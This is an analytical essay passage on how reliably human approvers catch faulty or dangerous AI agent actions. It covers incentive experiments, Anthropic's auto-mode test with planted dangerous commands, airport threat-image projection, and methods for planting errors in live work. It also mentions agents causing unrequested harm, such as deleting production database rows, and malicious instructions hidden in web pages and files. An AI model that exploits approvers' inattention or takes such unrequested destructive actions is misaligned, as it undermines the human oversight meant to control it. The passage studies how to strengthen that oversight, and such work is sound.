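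Approvers may not recognize those faulty requests as faulty. They can only count the errors they catch, and with a high threshold they miss most of them. At 5% prevalence, the ideal approver with a d' of 1.5 catches 11% of faults and makes about nine rejections per 1,000 actions. If prevalence rises to 20% and the approver's threshold stays the same, rejections increase to about 25 per 1,000 actions, while missed faults increase from 44 to 177. Over the next hundred actions, the approver would expect to reject two or three instead of one, and could easily mistake the increase for bad luck.

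The change is much easier for an organisation to see than for a single approver. Neely reports that the heart-sound researchers look to organisations for a solution because organisations can monitor patterns across thousands of decisions. In a company with 50 such approvers, each handling 1,000 actions, total rejections would rise from about 440 to about 1,260.

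## Incentives, awareness of the test and session length

The best threshold for rejecting an action depends on how common errors are and on how much harm results from approving a bad action or rejecting a good one. But approvers mostly weigh the consequences they face themselves. A paid study participant, for example, loses nothing if an agent deletes a company's customer database. Pay, deadlines and instructions can therefore change the detection rate even when approvers' ability stays the same.

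Paying reviewers per action rewards the quickest verdict, which is usually acceptance, because rejecting an action often means explaining what is wrong with it. At 20 pence per action, a reviewer who checks each one for two minutes earns £6 an hour, while one who glances at each for ten seconds earns £72.

A bonus for accuracy gives people little reason to check carefully when errors are rare. If 5 of 100 actions contain errors and each correct verdict earns 10 pence, someone who accepts everything earns £9.50, and perfect checking would add only 50 pence. Paying a bonus for each error caught, with no penalty for false alarms, lets people earn the most by rejecting everything.

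When a test has no real consequences, participants have less reason to check, because missing an error does no damage. But they may also be more willing to object, because rejecting a sound action doesn't delay anyone's work.

### When accepting is the sensible choice

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues show in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) that a person can rationally accept an AI's answer even when their own would be better. Let a be the probability that the AI is right and h the probability that the person would be right working alone. A right answer earns R, a wrong one costs L, and working alone takes effort worth E. Accepting is worth aR − (1 − a)L on average, and working alone is worth hR − (1 − h)L − E. Accepting is therefore at least as good when

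a ≥ h − E/(R + L)

With a reward of 6 pence, no penalty and effort worth a penny, the last term is about 17 percentage points, so someone who would be right 90% of the time alone should accept the answers of an AI that is right 75% of the time. With a reward of £6, the term is only 0.17 percentage points, and they should do the work themselves.

Holstein and colleagues tested a remedy, which is to pay people extra for correct answers they work out themselves. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. Participants saw the AI's label and its confidence, then either accepted the label or chose one themselves:

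| Pay scheme | Per correct answer | Bonus for a correct answer of one's own | AI label accepted outright | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bonus | 6p | None | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Uniform bonus | 3p | 3p on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 6p when the AI's confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses made people accept the AI's label much less often, but part of the drop came from people who chose to answer for themselves and then entered the AI's label anyway. The rate of this was 45% with the uniform bonus, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some of these people will have agreed with the AI, but others admitted that they were collecting the bonus.

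The paper reports the small differences in accuracy as highly significant, which is hard to believe. The differences are about 0.1 standard deviations, and with 60 people per group that should give a t-statistic of about 0.5, not the published 5 or 6. The analysis may have treated its statistical weights as extra observations. The targeted bonus looked most useful on images that people classify better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 50% to 57%, but by the same calculation that rise could also be due to chance. The experiment clearly shows that pay changes whether people accept an AI's answer, but not that it makes them more accurate.

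### A bonus that changed nothing

In a much larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables of company emissions. They scored each person on seven tables, four of which came with a planted wrong figure, and offered half the participants a bonus of 75 pence for finishing in the most accurate 10%.

The bonus had no meaningful effect, perhaps because it was so small. A one-in-ten chance of 75 pence is worth 7.5 pence, or less than a penny for each of the ten tables participants saw, on top of a fixed payment of £1.95. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already doing their best. More effort wouldn't help participants catch errors they didn't know how to recognise. They handled 82% of the misspelled numbers correctly, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the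 rules for counting emissions.

Participants rejected fewer figures when rejecting took more effort. Half had to type the correct figure each time they rejected one, while the others only had to click "incorrect". Those who had to type corrections missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so their accuracy was about the same (68% against 66%). They seem to have wanted more evidence before rejecting. A company that makes approvers justify every rejection but lets them accept with one click could get the same result.

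### Stakes, feedback and time limits

Shaw and Nave found a larger effect when they combined payment with feedback. For their 2026 paper, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, they gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others. In one experiment with 450 people, about half received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right.

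With payment and feedback, people who consulted the assistant overrode its wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% without. They overrode its correct advice 8% of the time, compared with 12% without. If overrides count as rejections, d' rises from about 0.3 to 1.2, while c falls only from 1.0 to 0.8. So people became better at telling good advice from bad, rather than simply more suspicious.

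The experiment can't separate the effects of payment and feedback. Feedback may have caused most of the change by showing people that the assistant was often wrong, and approvers at work seldom get feedback so quickly. Even with both payment and feedback, people followed wrong advice more than half the time.

Shaw and Nave tested whether people accept more bad advice from an AI assistant when they have less time to check it. In their study of 485 people, accuracy fell from 52% to 39% with a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. People who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). They followed its correct answers less often (67% instead of 80%), possibly because some ran out of time.

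Penalties for mistakes might also encourage people to admit that they don't know, which for an approver could mean passing an action to a colleague. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about obscure visual details in films, choosing questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In one experiment, with 843 people, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

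| | Declined, no stakes | Declined, with stakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI advice available | 32% | 41% |
| AI advice available | 2% | 8% |

With advice available, the stakes also raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 16%, and people asked for advice less often. But they still declined far less than people without AI.

Under these payments, declining is the better choice only for people who think they are less than 50% likely to be right. In an earlier experiment with the same payments, people with access to AI rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average. A penalty won't make approvers decline a decision they have no doubts about.

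### Correcting an AI's mark or a colleague's

Whether people catch a mistake may also depend on who they think made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), published in *PNAS Nexus*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review one piece of student work each. The work came with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of its five answers were right. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, for which the fair mark was 8, while others saw work with only one, for which it was 2. The researchers randomly labelled the mark as coming from a colleague or an AI, and the teachers then gave their own mark.

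When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.58 points for those who thought an AI had given it. This raw difference is about 14%, and the published figure of 22% adjusts for the teachers' characteristics and location. When the mark was too generous, the two groups did not clearly differ, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

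A teacher who left the 5 alone would be three points out, so teachers corrected roughly half of the harsh error on average. Half of them could have fixed it completely while the rest left it alone, or everyone could have moved the mark halfway, so these distances don't give a detection rate. They don't give a false alarm rate either, because every mark they reviewed was wrong.

Teachers had nothing at stake in marking accurately, because the researchers gave 50 cents to charity for each completed survey regardless of accuracy, and no real student received the mark. The remaining error can't be due to a lack of information, because teachers could work out the fair mark by counting from the list.

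Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers let the AI's harsh mark stand because they thought the AI was more competent. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both scenarios, which contradicts that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing their mark, so they may partly have been justifying their choice.

### Little evidence on accountability

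The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the tendency to over-rely on automated advice appears to vary with accountability. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a pattern that fits this. Nine of the studies it reviewed found over-reliance, and five of those used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. All four studies that found no over-reliance used experts on tasks from their own field. The survey suggests that missing incentives explain much of the difference, but the experts also knew more about their tasks, so the comparison can't separate motivation from knowledge.

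Few experiments randomly vary pay or accountability for people approving an agent's actions. The experiments above used images, tables, puzzles and film questions, while Ghosh and colleagues offered every participant in their plan study the same chance of a bonus. A direct test would randomly assign approvers either to work anonymously or to explain a sample of their decisions to a manager afterwards. The manager would have to ask about approvals as well as rejections, because otherwise approvers could avoid awkward questions by approving everything.

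### What approvers know about the test

A researcher who tells participants to look for errors measures how well they can search. Participants then know that errors exist, treat finding them as the main task and may know what kind to expect. Someone who approves an agent's commands while trying to finish a program has none of those advantages. To measure ordinary vigilance, researchers have to give participants another task and hide the purpose of the study.

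Even a general warning can change what people notice. In an experiment on AI-assisted classification described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants warned that the AI could be wrong later said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of those who weren't warned. These are recollections, so they don't show how many errors either group rejected.

When the study's purpose is hidden, participants who notice a planted error may suspect that the study is about errors and start looking for more. The safest design therefore plants a single error per person, but this requires many participants and makes it impossible to calculate d' for an individual.

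At the other extreme, players of the browser game from scalex.dev knew that some commands were threats, and they lost points for both misses and false alarms. About a third of the commands were threats. Players caught most of the obviously destructive commands but blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time. Although 35% of players caught every threat, only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

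### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes the largest test so far of how people approve an agent's commands when they don't know what the researchers are measuring. In the study, 1,053 paid testers used Anthropic's coding agent in an environment built for the purpose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the company that had recruited the testers recorded whether they approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

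Testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode, an automated check that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked six that the check allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
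| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' vetoes to the check's would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands the check allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their catches had been unrelated to the check's, so they tended to miss the same commands it did.

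With so many testers, the sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. The choice of commands adds more uncertainty, because Anthropic doesn't list them or say how many different ones it used. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the 89% may not apply when the danger is less clear. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous requests in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority.

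The testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects. Someone who knows that an environment is disposable may reasonably not care whether a command wipes it. Knowing that they were being evaluated should have made the testers more careful, but they probably assumed that the evaluation concerned their coding. Their understanding of the commands also matters, because people who don't know what a command does can't recognise it as dangerous. They are described as "professional testers" in Anthropic's text but as "paid developers" in the chart caption reproduced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026).

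Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers on ordinary prompts, so we can't calculate their d'. If they rejected 3% of ordinary prompts, d' would be about 0.8. If they rejected 13.6%, it would be zero, meaning they blocked at random. The post also gives no false alarm rate for the automated check on these sessions, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Gusto, which uses auto mode, reports that the check blocks something in about 10% of sessions. This suggests that the check doesn't block everything, but it doesn't show how often its blocks are mistaken.

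The post also announced that auto mode would become the default for many users, so Anthropic was using its own data to justify a product change. That is a reason to want the full results and an independent replication, but it doesn't make a 75-percentage-point gap likely to disappear. Willison, an independent software developer, accepted that auto mode is better than constant confirmation requests, but asked for more independent evidence for Anthropic's claim that it also stops malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

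### Why blocking fell as sessions went on

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed the same. Anthropic attributes the fall to longer sessions. Even early on, testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands, so session length can't be the main reason for the low overall rate.

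Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. If the researchers did not choose the command's position at random, the late group may have included more people who click through prompts quickly, since they would reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the position or how many testers were in each group.

If the fall is real, it has at least three possible causes. Testers may have become tired and paid less attention, developed a habit of clicking "approve" as soon as a prompt appeared, or learned that dangerous prompts were rare.

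Expecting less danger after a run of harmless prompts would be partly reasonable. Someone who starts with no idea how common dangerous prompts are, and then sees n harmless ones, should put the chance that the next is dangerous at 1/(n + 2), according to Laplace's rule of succession. That is 14% after five prompts and 2% after 50. But a plainly destructive command should still stand out at 2%, so this kind of learning would probably do harm mainly by persuading people that prompts aren't worth reading.

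Beck and colleagues found no sign of such learning over a short run. Half their participants saw three wrong figures first and the other half saw three correct ones, but the two groups' performance on the next seven did not differ meaningfully. Three items may be too few, though, and participants received no feedback.

In the browser game, players missed fewer threats after the first couple of commands, then more towards the end. The game's author says players may have been rushing to complete more commands before time ran out. That explanation fits the late rise better than fatigue does, because the rise appeared whether players had completed few commands or many.

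The testers' responses to ordinary prompts could help distinguish the causes. If they had learned that danger was rare, they should have rejected fewer ordinary prompts as the session went on. If they were tired, they might have made more mistakes of both kinds, as people did when their minds wandered in the experiment by Dewis and colleagues. If they were clicking out of habit, they should have approved many prompts too quickly to have read them. An experimenter could also give some testers a break after 40 prompts, change the prompt's appearance for others, and tell a third group that an earlier prompt had been dangerous. A recovery after the break would suggest fatigue, and a recovery after the change in appearance would suggest habit.

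### Approvals in ordinary use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). The rise could mean that users have become less careful, that the agent makes fewer bad requests, or that different people are using it. The figure also excludes many actions that users allowed without a prompt. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some commands without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

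Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Plans may get more attention than commands because they are rarer and easier to read. But people can also reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want something added, and a command contains less to disagree with. Neither figure measures how many errors users catch.

Users also differ in what they read before approving a command. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 32% of the software practitioners said they check which file a request names, and 25% said they focus on the command or the title. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 of the 290 reports of file damage analysed involved approval prompts that did not make the effect of a command clear. A request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains, so a bonus or a rest would not help someone who sees only the request.

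Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm as serious as deleting rows from a production database, without an explicit request, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

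These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involve serious harm, and all 63 are flagged. If the safety systems flag a total of 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, the shares will be 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes are equally dangerous. To rule this out, we would need to know how often sessions in each mode are flagged.

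Users also chose their mode. People who kept manual approval may have done so because they worked on production systems, where mistakes do more damage. The comparison would then reflect the risks of their work as well as the quality of their approvals. Randomly assigning modes would remove that difference, and counting harm across all of the users' sessions would avoid the problem with flagging.

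## From a detection rate in a study to a detection rate at work

A study's detection rate applies to a workplace only if conditions there are similar. Errors must be about as common and of the same kinds, and the people approving the agents' work must have similar knowledge, stakes, time and access to other evidence.

In interviews, regular AI users told Dissanayake and colleagues that they checked AI output less when they were short of time, when little depended on the result, and once the AI had done well for a while. One said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". In the experiment that followed, participants wore glasses that recorded where they looked and a watch that took physiological measurements, so they may have been more careful than they would be at their own desks.

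For now, knowledge of the work seems a better basis than familiarity with agents for judging whether a company's approvers are comparable to a study's participants. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who knew Python better repaired more silent defects, but they found no such link for experience with agents. Staff who use coding agents every day may therefore do no better than the participants did, although with 36 participants the study could have missed a modest effect of experience with agents.

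An approver at work may gather more or less evidence than a study participant. The approver may be able to ask the colleague who owns a folder, which a participant can't do, but might skip web searches that a participant would have time for.

### Adjusting for the mix of errors

If only the mix of errors differs, reweighting can correct for it. Multiply the detection rate for each kind of error, d, by that kind's share of the errors at work, w, and add up the results:

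detection rate at work = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Suppose nine in ten errors at work are as hard to catch as the hardest coding defect (8% detection rate) and the rest are as easy as the easiest one (75%). The detection rate at work would then be 0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 8%, or about 15%.

The shares are hard to find out because a company's records contain only the errors that somebody noticed. Of 100 errors in this example, approvers would catch an average of 7.5 of the ten easy ones and 7.2 of the 90 hard ones. The two kinds would therefore look about equally common in the records, and reweighting with those shares would give a detection rate of 42% instead of 15%. The company could correct for this by dividing the number of catches of each kind by the study's detection rate for that kind. For the hard errors, 7.2 divided by 8% gives 90. Any kind of error that nobody has ever caught would still be missing.

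The result also depends on how precisely the study measured each rate. The 8% comes from one repair in 12 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 38%. If that kind of error makes up nine-tenths of the errors at work, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 42%. Also adjusting for the approvers' skill would require a rate for every combination of defect and skill level. With six defects and three skill levels, the study's 71 attempts would average about four for each of the 18 combinations.

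### Why reweighting can't adjust for prevalence

Reweighting assumes that approvers are as likely to catch a given error at work as in the study, but that likelihood depends on how common errors are. The ideal approver with a d' of 1.5 catches 77% of faults when half the actions are faulty and 11% when 5% are. Reweighting the 50% study so that faulty items count as 5% of the total leaves the detection rate at 77%, because the rate is calculated from the faulty items alone.

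The reweighted results would also underestimate the share of rejections that are justified. At 5% prevalence, a detection rate of 77% and a false alarm rate of 23% would mean that about 15% of rejections are justified. The approver's real rates at that prevalence are 11% and 0.3%, which means that about two-thirds of rejections are justified.

We can't use signal detection theory to predict a detection rate at work from one in a study unless we know how far a particular group of approvers will shift its threshold. The radiologists in the clinic shifted theirs much less than the theory predicts for someone who considers misses and false alarms equally bad.

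### What realistic prevalence costs

Researchers can instead run the study at the prevalence found at work, but they need many more approvals. At 1% prevalence, observing 30 faulty items takes about 3,000 approvals. If each approval takes 30 seconds, that is 25 hours of participants' time. At 50% prevalence, observing 30 faulty items would take half an hour.

Thirty faulty items still don't give a precise rate. If approvers catch about half of them, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. Reducing that margin to 10 points takes about 96 faulty items, or 9,600 approvals. Measuring the difference in detection rate between two displays to within 10 points takes about 19,000 approvals for each.

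If a study divides 3,000 actions among 30 people, 100 each, and 1% of actions are faulty at random, about 11 people will see no faulty action. A hundred actions may also be too few for anyone to learn that faults are rare. One person who reviewed all 3,000 would probably learn this, but would also get tired, and the result would describe only that person.

### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Planting errors in live work avoids most of this cost, because the approvers are already making thousands of decisions. Threat image projection (TIP), an airport system that inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images, works this way.

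The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) allows two ways of showing screeners a fictional threat. One projects a weapon into the image of a passenger's real bag. The other shows a complete image of a bag that isn't there, so the airport must prevent screeners from seeing which bags enter the machine. In the version of the rules in force in January 2020, the system may not warn the screener beforehand or interfere with the normal working of the X-ray machine. After the screener responds or fails to respond to a fictional threat, a message reveals that it was fictional. A message also informs screeners if they raised an alarm when there was no fictional threat. The system stores each screener's results for at least a year.

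In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years. The software put a fictional threat into 2.9% of the images, and the screeners knew it was monitoring them. When they caught one, they had to inspect the same bag again without it, so a test never replaced the real check.

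The system measures the hit rate, the share of fictional threats that a screener catches. A hit rate based on a few threats is a poor measure of an individual screener, because some threats are much easier to see than others. Buser and colleagues therefore calculated reliability, the share of the variation in hit rates that reflects real differences between screeners. When the average hit rate was below 90%, about 100 threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. At 2.9% prevalence, a screener sees 100 threats in about 3,400 bags.

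If a score can affect someone's job, the usual advice is a reliability of at least 0.8 and preferably 0.9. Reaching 0.9 took 481 threats on average, or about 16,600 bags. That reliability became harder to reach as hit rates rose, because most screeners' scores were close together near the top of the scale. In the last six months of the data, it would have taken 728 threats per screener, and no screener saw that many.

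Buser and colleagues could not calculate d' because the system didn't provide a usable false alarm rate. Screeners reject many bags for legitimate reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid, and the system recorded only the total number of rejections. A company that plants errors among an agent's actions would have the same problem unless someone checked a sample of the other rejections to see which were justified.

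### Are the fictional threats as hard to find as real ones?

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose hit rate on the fictional threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fictional ones. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting someone who scores 90% on fictional threats to catch 90% of real ones. The 79% also depends on the tests the airport chose, because screeners did much worse on the most complex ones. The fictional threats are better for comparing screeners with each other, or tracking the same screeners over time, than for estimating how many real weapons get through.

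One possible reason for the difference is that some fictional threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images. About a third had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene. In some, a bomb seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, and in others a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. These problems affected 65% of the images where the software had put the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those where the threat was in a bag.

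These flaws seem to have made only a small difference to the hit rate. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested 83 other screeners on the same images. Threats lying at an odd angle to the objects around them were easier to catch, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. Without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would have risen from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%.

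Planted agent errors can have similar flaws. A fake command might use a folder name that doesn't exist in the project, or appear without the short delay that precedes a real one. Approvers who learned these signs would catch the planted errors without getting better at catching real ones. A company could check for this by asking people who know about the tests to pick out the planted requests from a mix of planted and real ones.

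### Does planting improve detection?

In laboratory experiments by Becker and colleagues, planting targets helped people find rare ones. The last experiment tested the role of feedback. Students who got no feedback improved only on the target planted most often, while those who got feedback also improved somewhat on the other target. This is an argument for telling approvers promptly when they have missed a planted error.

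Evidence from airports is weaker. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection compared with those that had not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But the airports that adopted it may also have had different training or equipment. Hit rates at the airport studied by Buser and colleagues rose over the four years, but screeners may have come to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least a tenth of them each year, which could have left many in use from one year to the next. A more convincing study would randomly vary how many fictional threats screeners see and compare their results on covert tests.

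Planting errors could also do harm. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who see threats only through the software may assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no fictional threat. An approver who flags a strange command could likewise assume it is safe after learning that it was not a test.

If planting improves detection by making errors more common, it also changes the detection rate it is meant to measure. Suppose one agent action in 1,000 is faulty and a company plants enough errors to raise the share to 3%. An ideal approver with a d' of 3, who considers misses and false alarms equally bad, would have caught 21% of faults before the programme and would catch 63% during it. If the planted errors are realistic, the company can correctly report 63% while the programme continues, but it shouldn't assume that approvers caught that many before or would still do so if the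 planting stopped.

A company can keep this effect small by planting very few errors. With 100,000 approvals a month, 1% of them faulty, adding 100 planted errors raises prevalence only to about 1.1%. If approvers catch about half the planted errors, the company can estimate its overall detection rate to within about 10 points. But it can't score individual approvers this way, because if 200 of them share the work, each sees one planted error every two months and would need more than 16 years to see 100.

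### Estimating the errors that nobody caught

Mills's method for software can also show roughly how many natural errors approvers let through. Let S be the number of planted errors, s the number of those that approvers caught, and n the number of natural errors they caught. The detection rate for planted errors is s/S. If approvers catch natural errors at the same rate, then n is that share of all the natural errors, N, and so

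N = n × S / s

Suppose a company plants 20 errors, and its approvers catch eight of them along with six natural errors. The estimate is 6 × 20 / 8, or 15 natural errors, of which nine got through.

This estimate is very uncertain. Catching eight of 20 planted errors is compatible with a true detection rate between about 19% and 64%, which would mean between nine and 31 natural errors. The estimate also assumes that all six natural catches were real errors. If two were false alarms, it would fall from 15 to 10.

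When planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones, the formula underestimates the number of natural errors. If approvers caught 40% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones, there were 30 natural errors and 24 got through, not the nine that the formula gives. Even a modest difference in difficulty can badly distort the estimated number of misses. Suppose screeners catch 90% of fictional threats and 79% of real ones, and 100 real threats pass through the airport. The screeners catch 79 and miss 21. The formula gives a total of 88 threats, which is only 12% too low, but that leaves an estimate of nine misses instead of 21.

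A different mix of errors can cause the same problem. Suppose the company had planted ten easy errors and ten hard ones:

| Kind of error | Planted | Planted errors caught | Natural errors caught | Estimated natural errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 10 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard | 10 | 1 | 3 | 30 |
| Both, calculated together | 20 | 8 | 6 | 15 |

The separate estimates add up to 34 natural errors instead of 15. Calculating them separately is better if the natural errors were mostly hard, but the result depends heavily on a single catch. Catching one more hard planted error would have reduced the total from 34 to 19.

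### Consent and lost trust

Planting errors in live work makes approvers the subjects of an experiment, sometimes without their agreement. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to study whether its reviewers would accept them. The reviewers did not know they were part of a study, which led to a dispute.

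The Hacker News (2021) reports that the researchers did not at first apply for ethics approval because they didn't think they were doing research on humans. The university's review board later agreed. According to Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting*, such boards don't generally regard computer science experiments as their concern. But this study depended on how people would respond to a deception, and it used up their time. The board's ruling did not make the Linux reviewers any more willing to take part.

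The university later stated that the study had consisted of four patches, one of them valid, and that none had got past review. The harm was mostly to trust. According to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021), the kernel community banned the whole university from contributing, and the department suspended the research. The department also had to explain, in the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), that five poor patches from a later project had been sent in good faith. Lu, Wu and Pakki (2021) apologised in *An open letter to the Linux community* for the extra work they had caused and promised to consult the community about future research.

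Airport screeners, by contrast, know that tests happen but not when. Approvers of agents' work could agree to the same arrangement before a programme starts. This may make them more alert, but the measured rate will still apply as long as the programme continues. Employees may find it hard to refuse, so it also matters what their employer does with the results. *Scare tactics*, a 2009 paper on frightening staff into better security habits, distinguishes tests of whether security works from exercises meant to teach people a lesson. It considers the exercises less ethical because they can cause anxiety and mistrust. Reporting results only for groups would reduce that risk, and individual scores from a few planted errors are too unreliable to justify a penalty.

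Secrecy can also fail in practice. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Congress's audit office, describes covert tests that local staff ran at American airports. When an outside contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse. Officials suspected that screeners could tell when local staff were testing them, and staff at seven of ten airports said it was hard to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. A company's own security team could have the same problem if approvers learn its habits.

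### Keeping a planted action harmless

A planted action must not run, even if the approver accepts it. Anthropic's test changed only the text on the screen. The safest design is to keep the fake request unconnected to any real command, so that clicking "approve" only records a verdict. Relying on software to recognise the fake request and block it is riskier, because a fault could let a destructive command through.

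The approver's response can also have effects outside the test. Someone who sees an agent trying to delete customer records might shut down a server, revoke passwords or wake a colleague. The organisers therefore need someone on duty who can reveal the test at once. If the fake request replaced a real one, the approver must then review the real one and decide on it separately, just as screeners inspect a bag again after a test.

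Approvers should also learn about the test soon afterwards. Otherwise, someone who approved a fake deletion may believe the files are gone and spend hours trying to restore them. But telling approvers immediately makes them more alert to later errors, so researchers running a one-off study can wait until the end of the session if the approver won't act on the false information before then.

Frequent planting can teach people that alarming requests are usually fake. In the example where planted errors raise prevalence from 0.1% to 3%, about 30 of every 31 faulty requests are tests. Approvers must therefore reject a suspected test exactly as they would a real fault. A separate button for reporting tests would encourage them to guess which faults are real.

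### What a report should disclose

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) is a useful example of how to report such a test, although its reviewers are AI programs. It tested them on 65 planted code defects of six kinds and 69 changes without planted defects. The checks stopped 64 of the 65 defects, and 44 of the main AI reviewer's 46 rejections named the planted defect. The paper also reports that most objections to the changes without planted defects named real weaknesses in the code or its tests, so counting every such objection as a false alarm would overstate the reviewers' errors.

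A study of human approvers should report at least the following:

| Subject | What readers need to know |
| --- | --- |
| Prevalence | The share of items with planted errors, the estimated share with natural ones, and what approvers were told about either |
| Errors | Where they came from, how many different ones there were, how serious they were, and the number of catches for each |
| Clean items | How the researchers established that they were correct |
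| Approvers | How the researchers recruited them, what they knew about the work, and how many dropped out of each group |
| Conditions | Pay, penalties, time limits, session length, and what evidence was available besides the request |
| Scoring | What counted as a catch or a false alarm, how "not sure" answers counted, and whether the researchers decided this beforehand |
| Results | The number of catches, misses, false alarms and correct acceptances, with intervals that allow for repeated people and items |
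| Live tests | Who consented, when debriefing took place, how the researchers kept planted actions from running, and any harm that occurred |

Long-running programmes should also report missing data and changes to the errors they plant. GAO found that nearly 14% of American airports had submitted no threat-projection results in the 2013 financial year, partly because the software didn't work on some new machines. GAO (2016) recommended that airports submit complete results, and later recorded that they had done so. The US airport security agency replaces images that nearly everyone catches. This makes the test more informative, but it lowers the average hit rate even if screeners are as good as before. Keeping a small set of errors unchanged, and never showing an approver the same one twice, would allow fair comparisons between years.

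Researchers can make their results much more useful by publishing a table with one row for each decision. Each row would give anonymous codes for the approver and the item, the item's position in the session, the kind of error (if any), the time taken and the verdict. A company could then recalculate the detection rate for its own mix of errors and check whether approvers caught fewer errors as the session went on.
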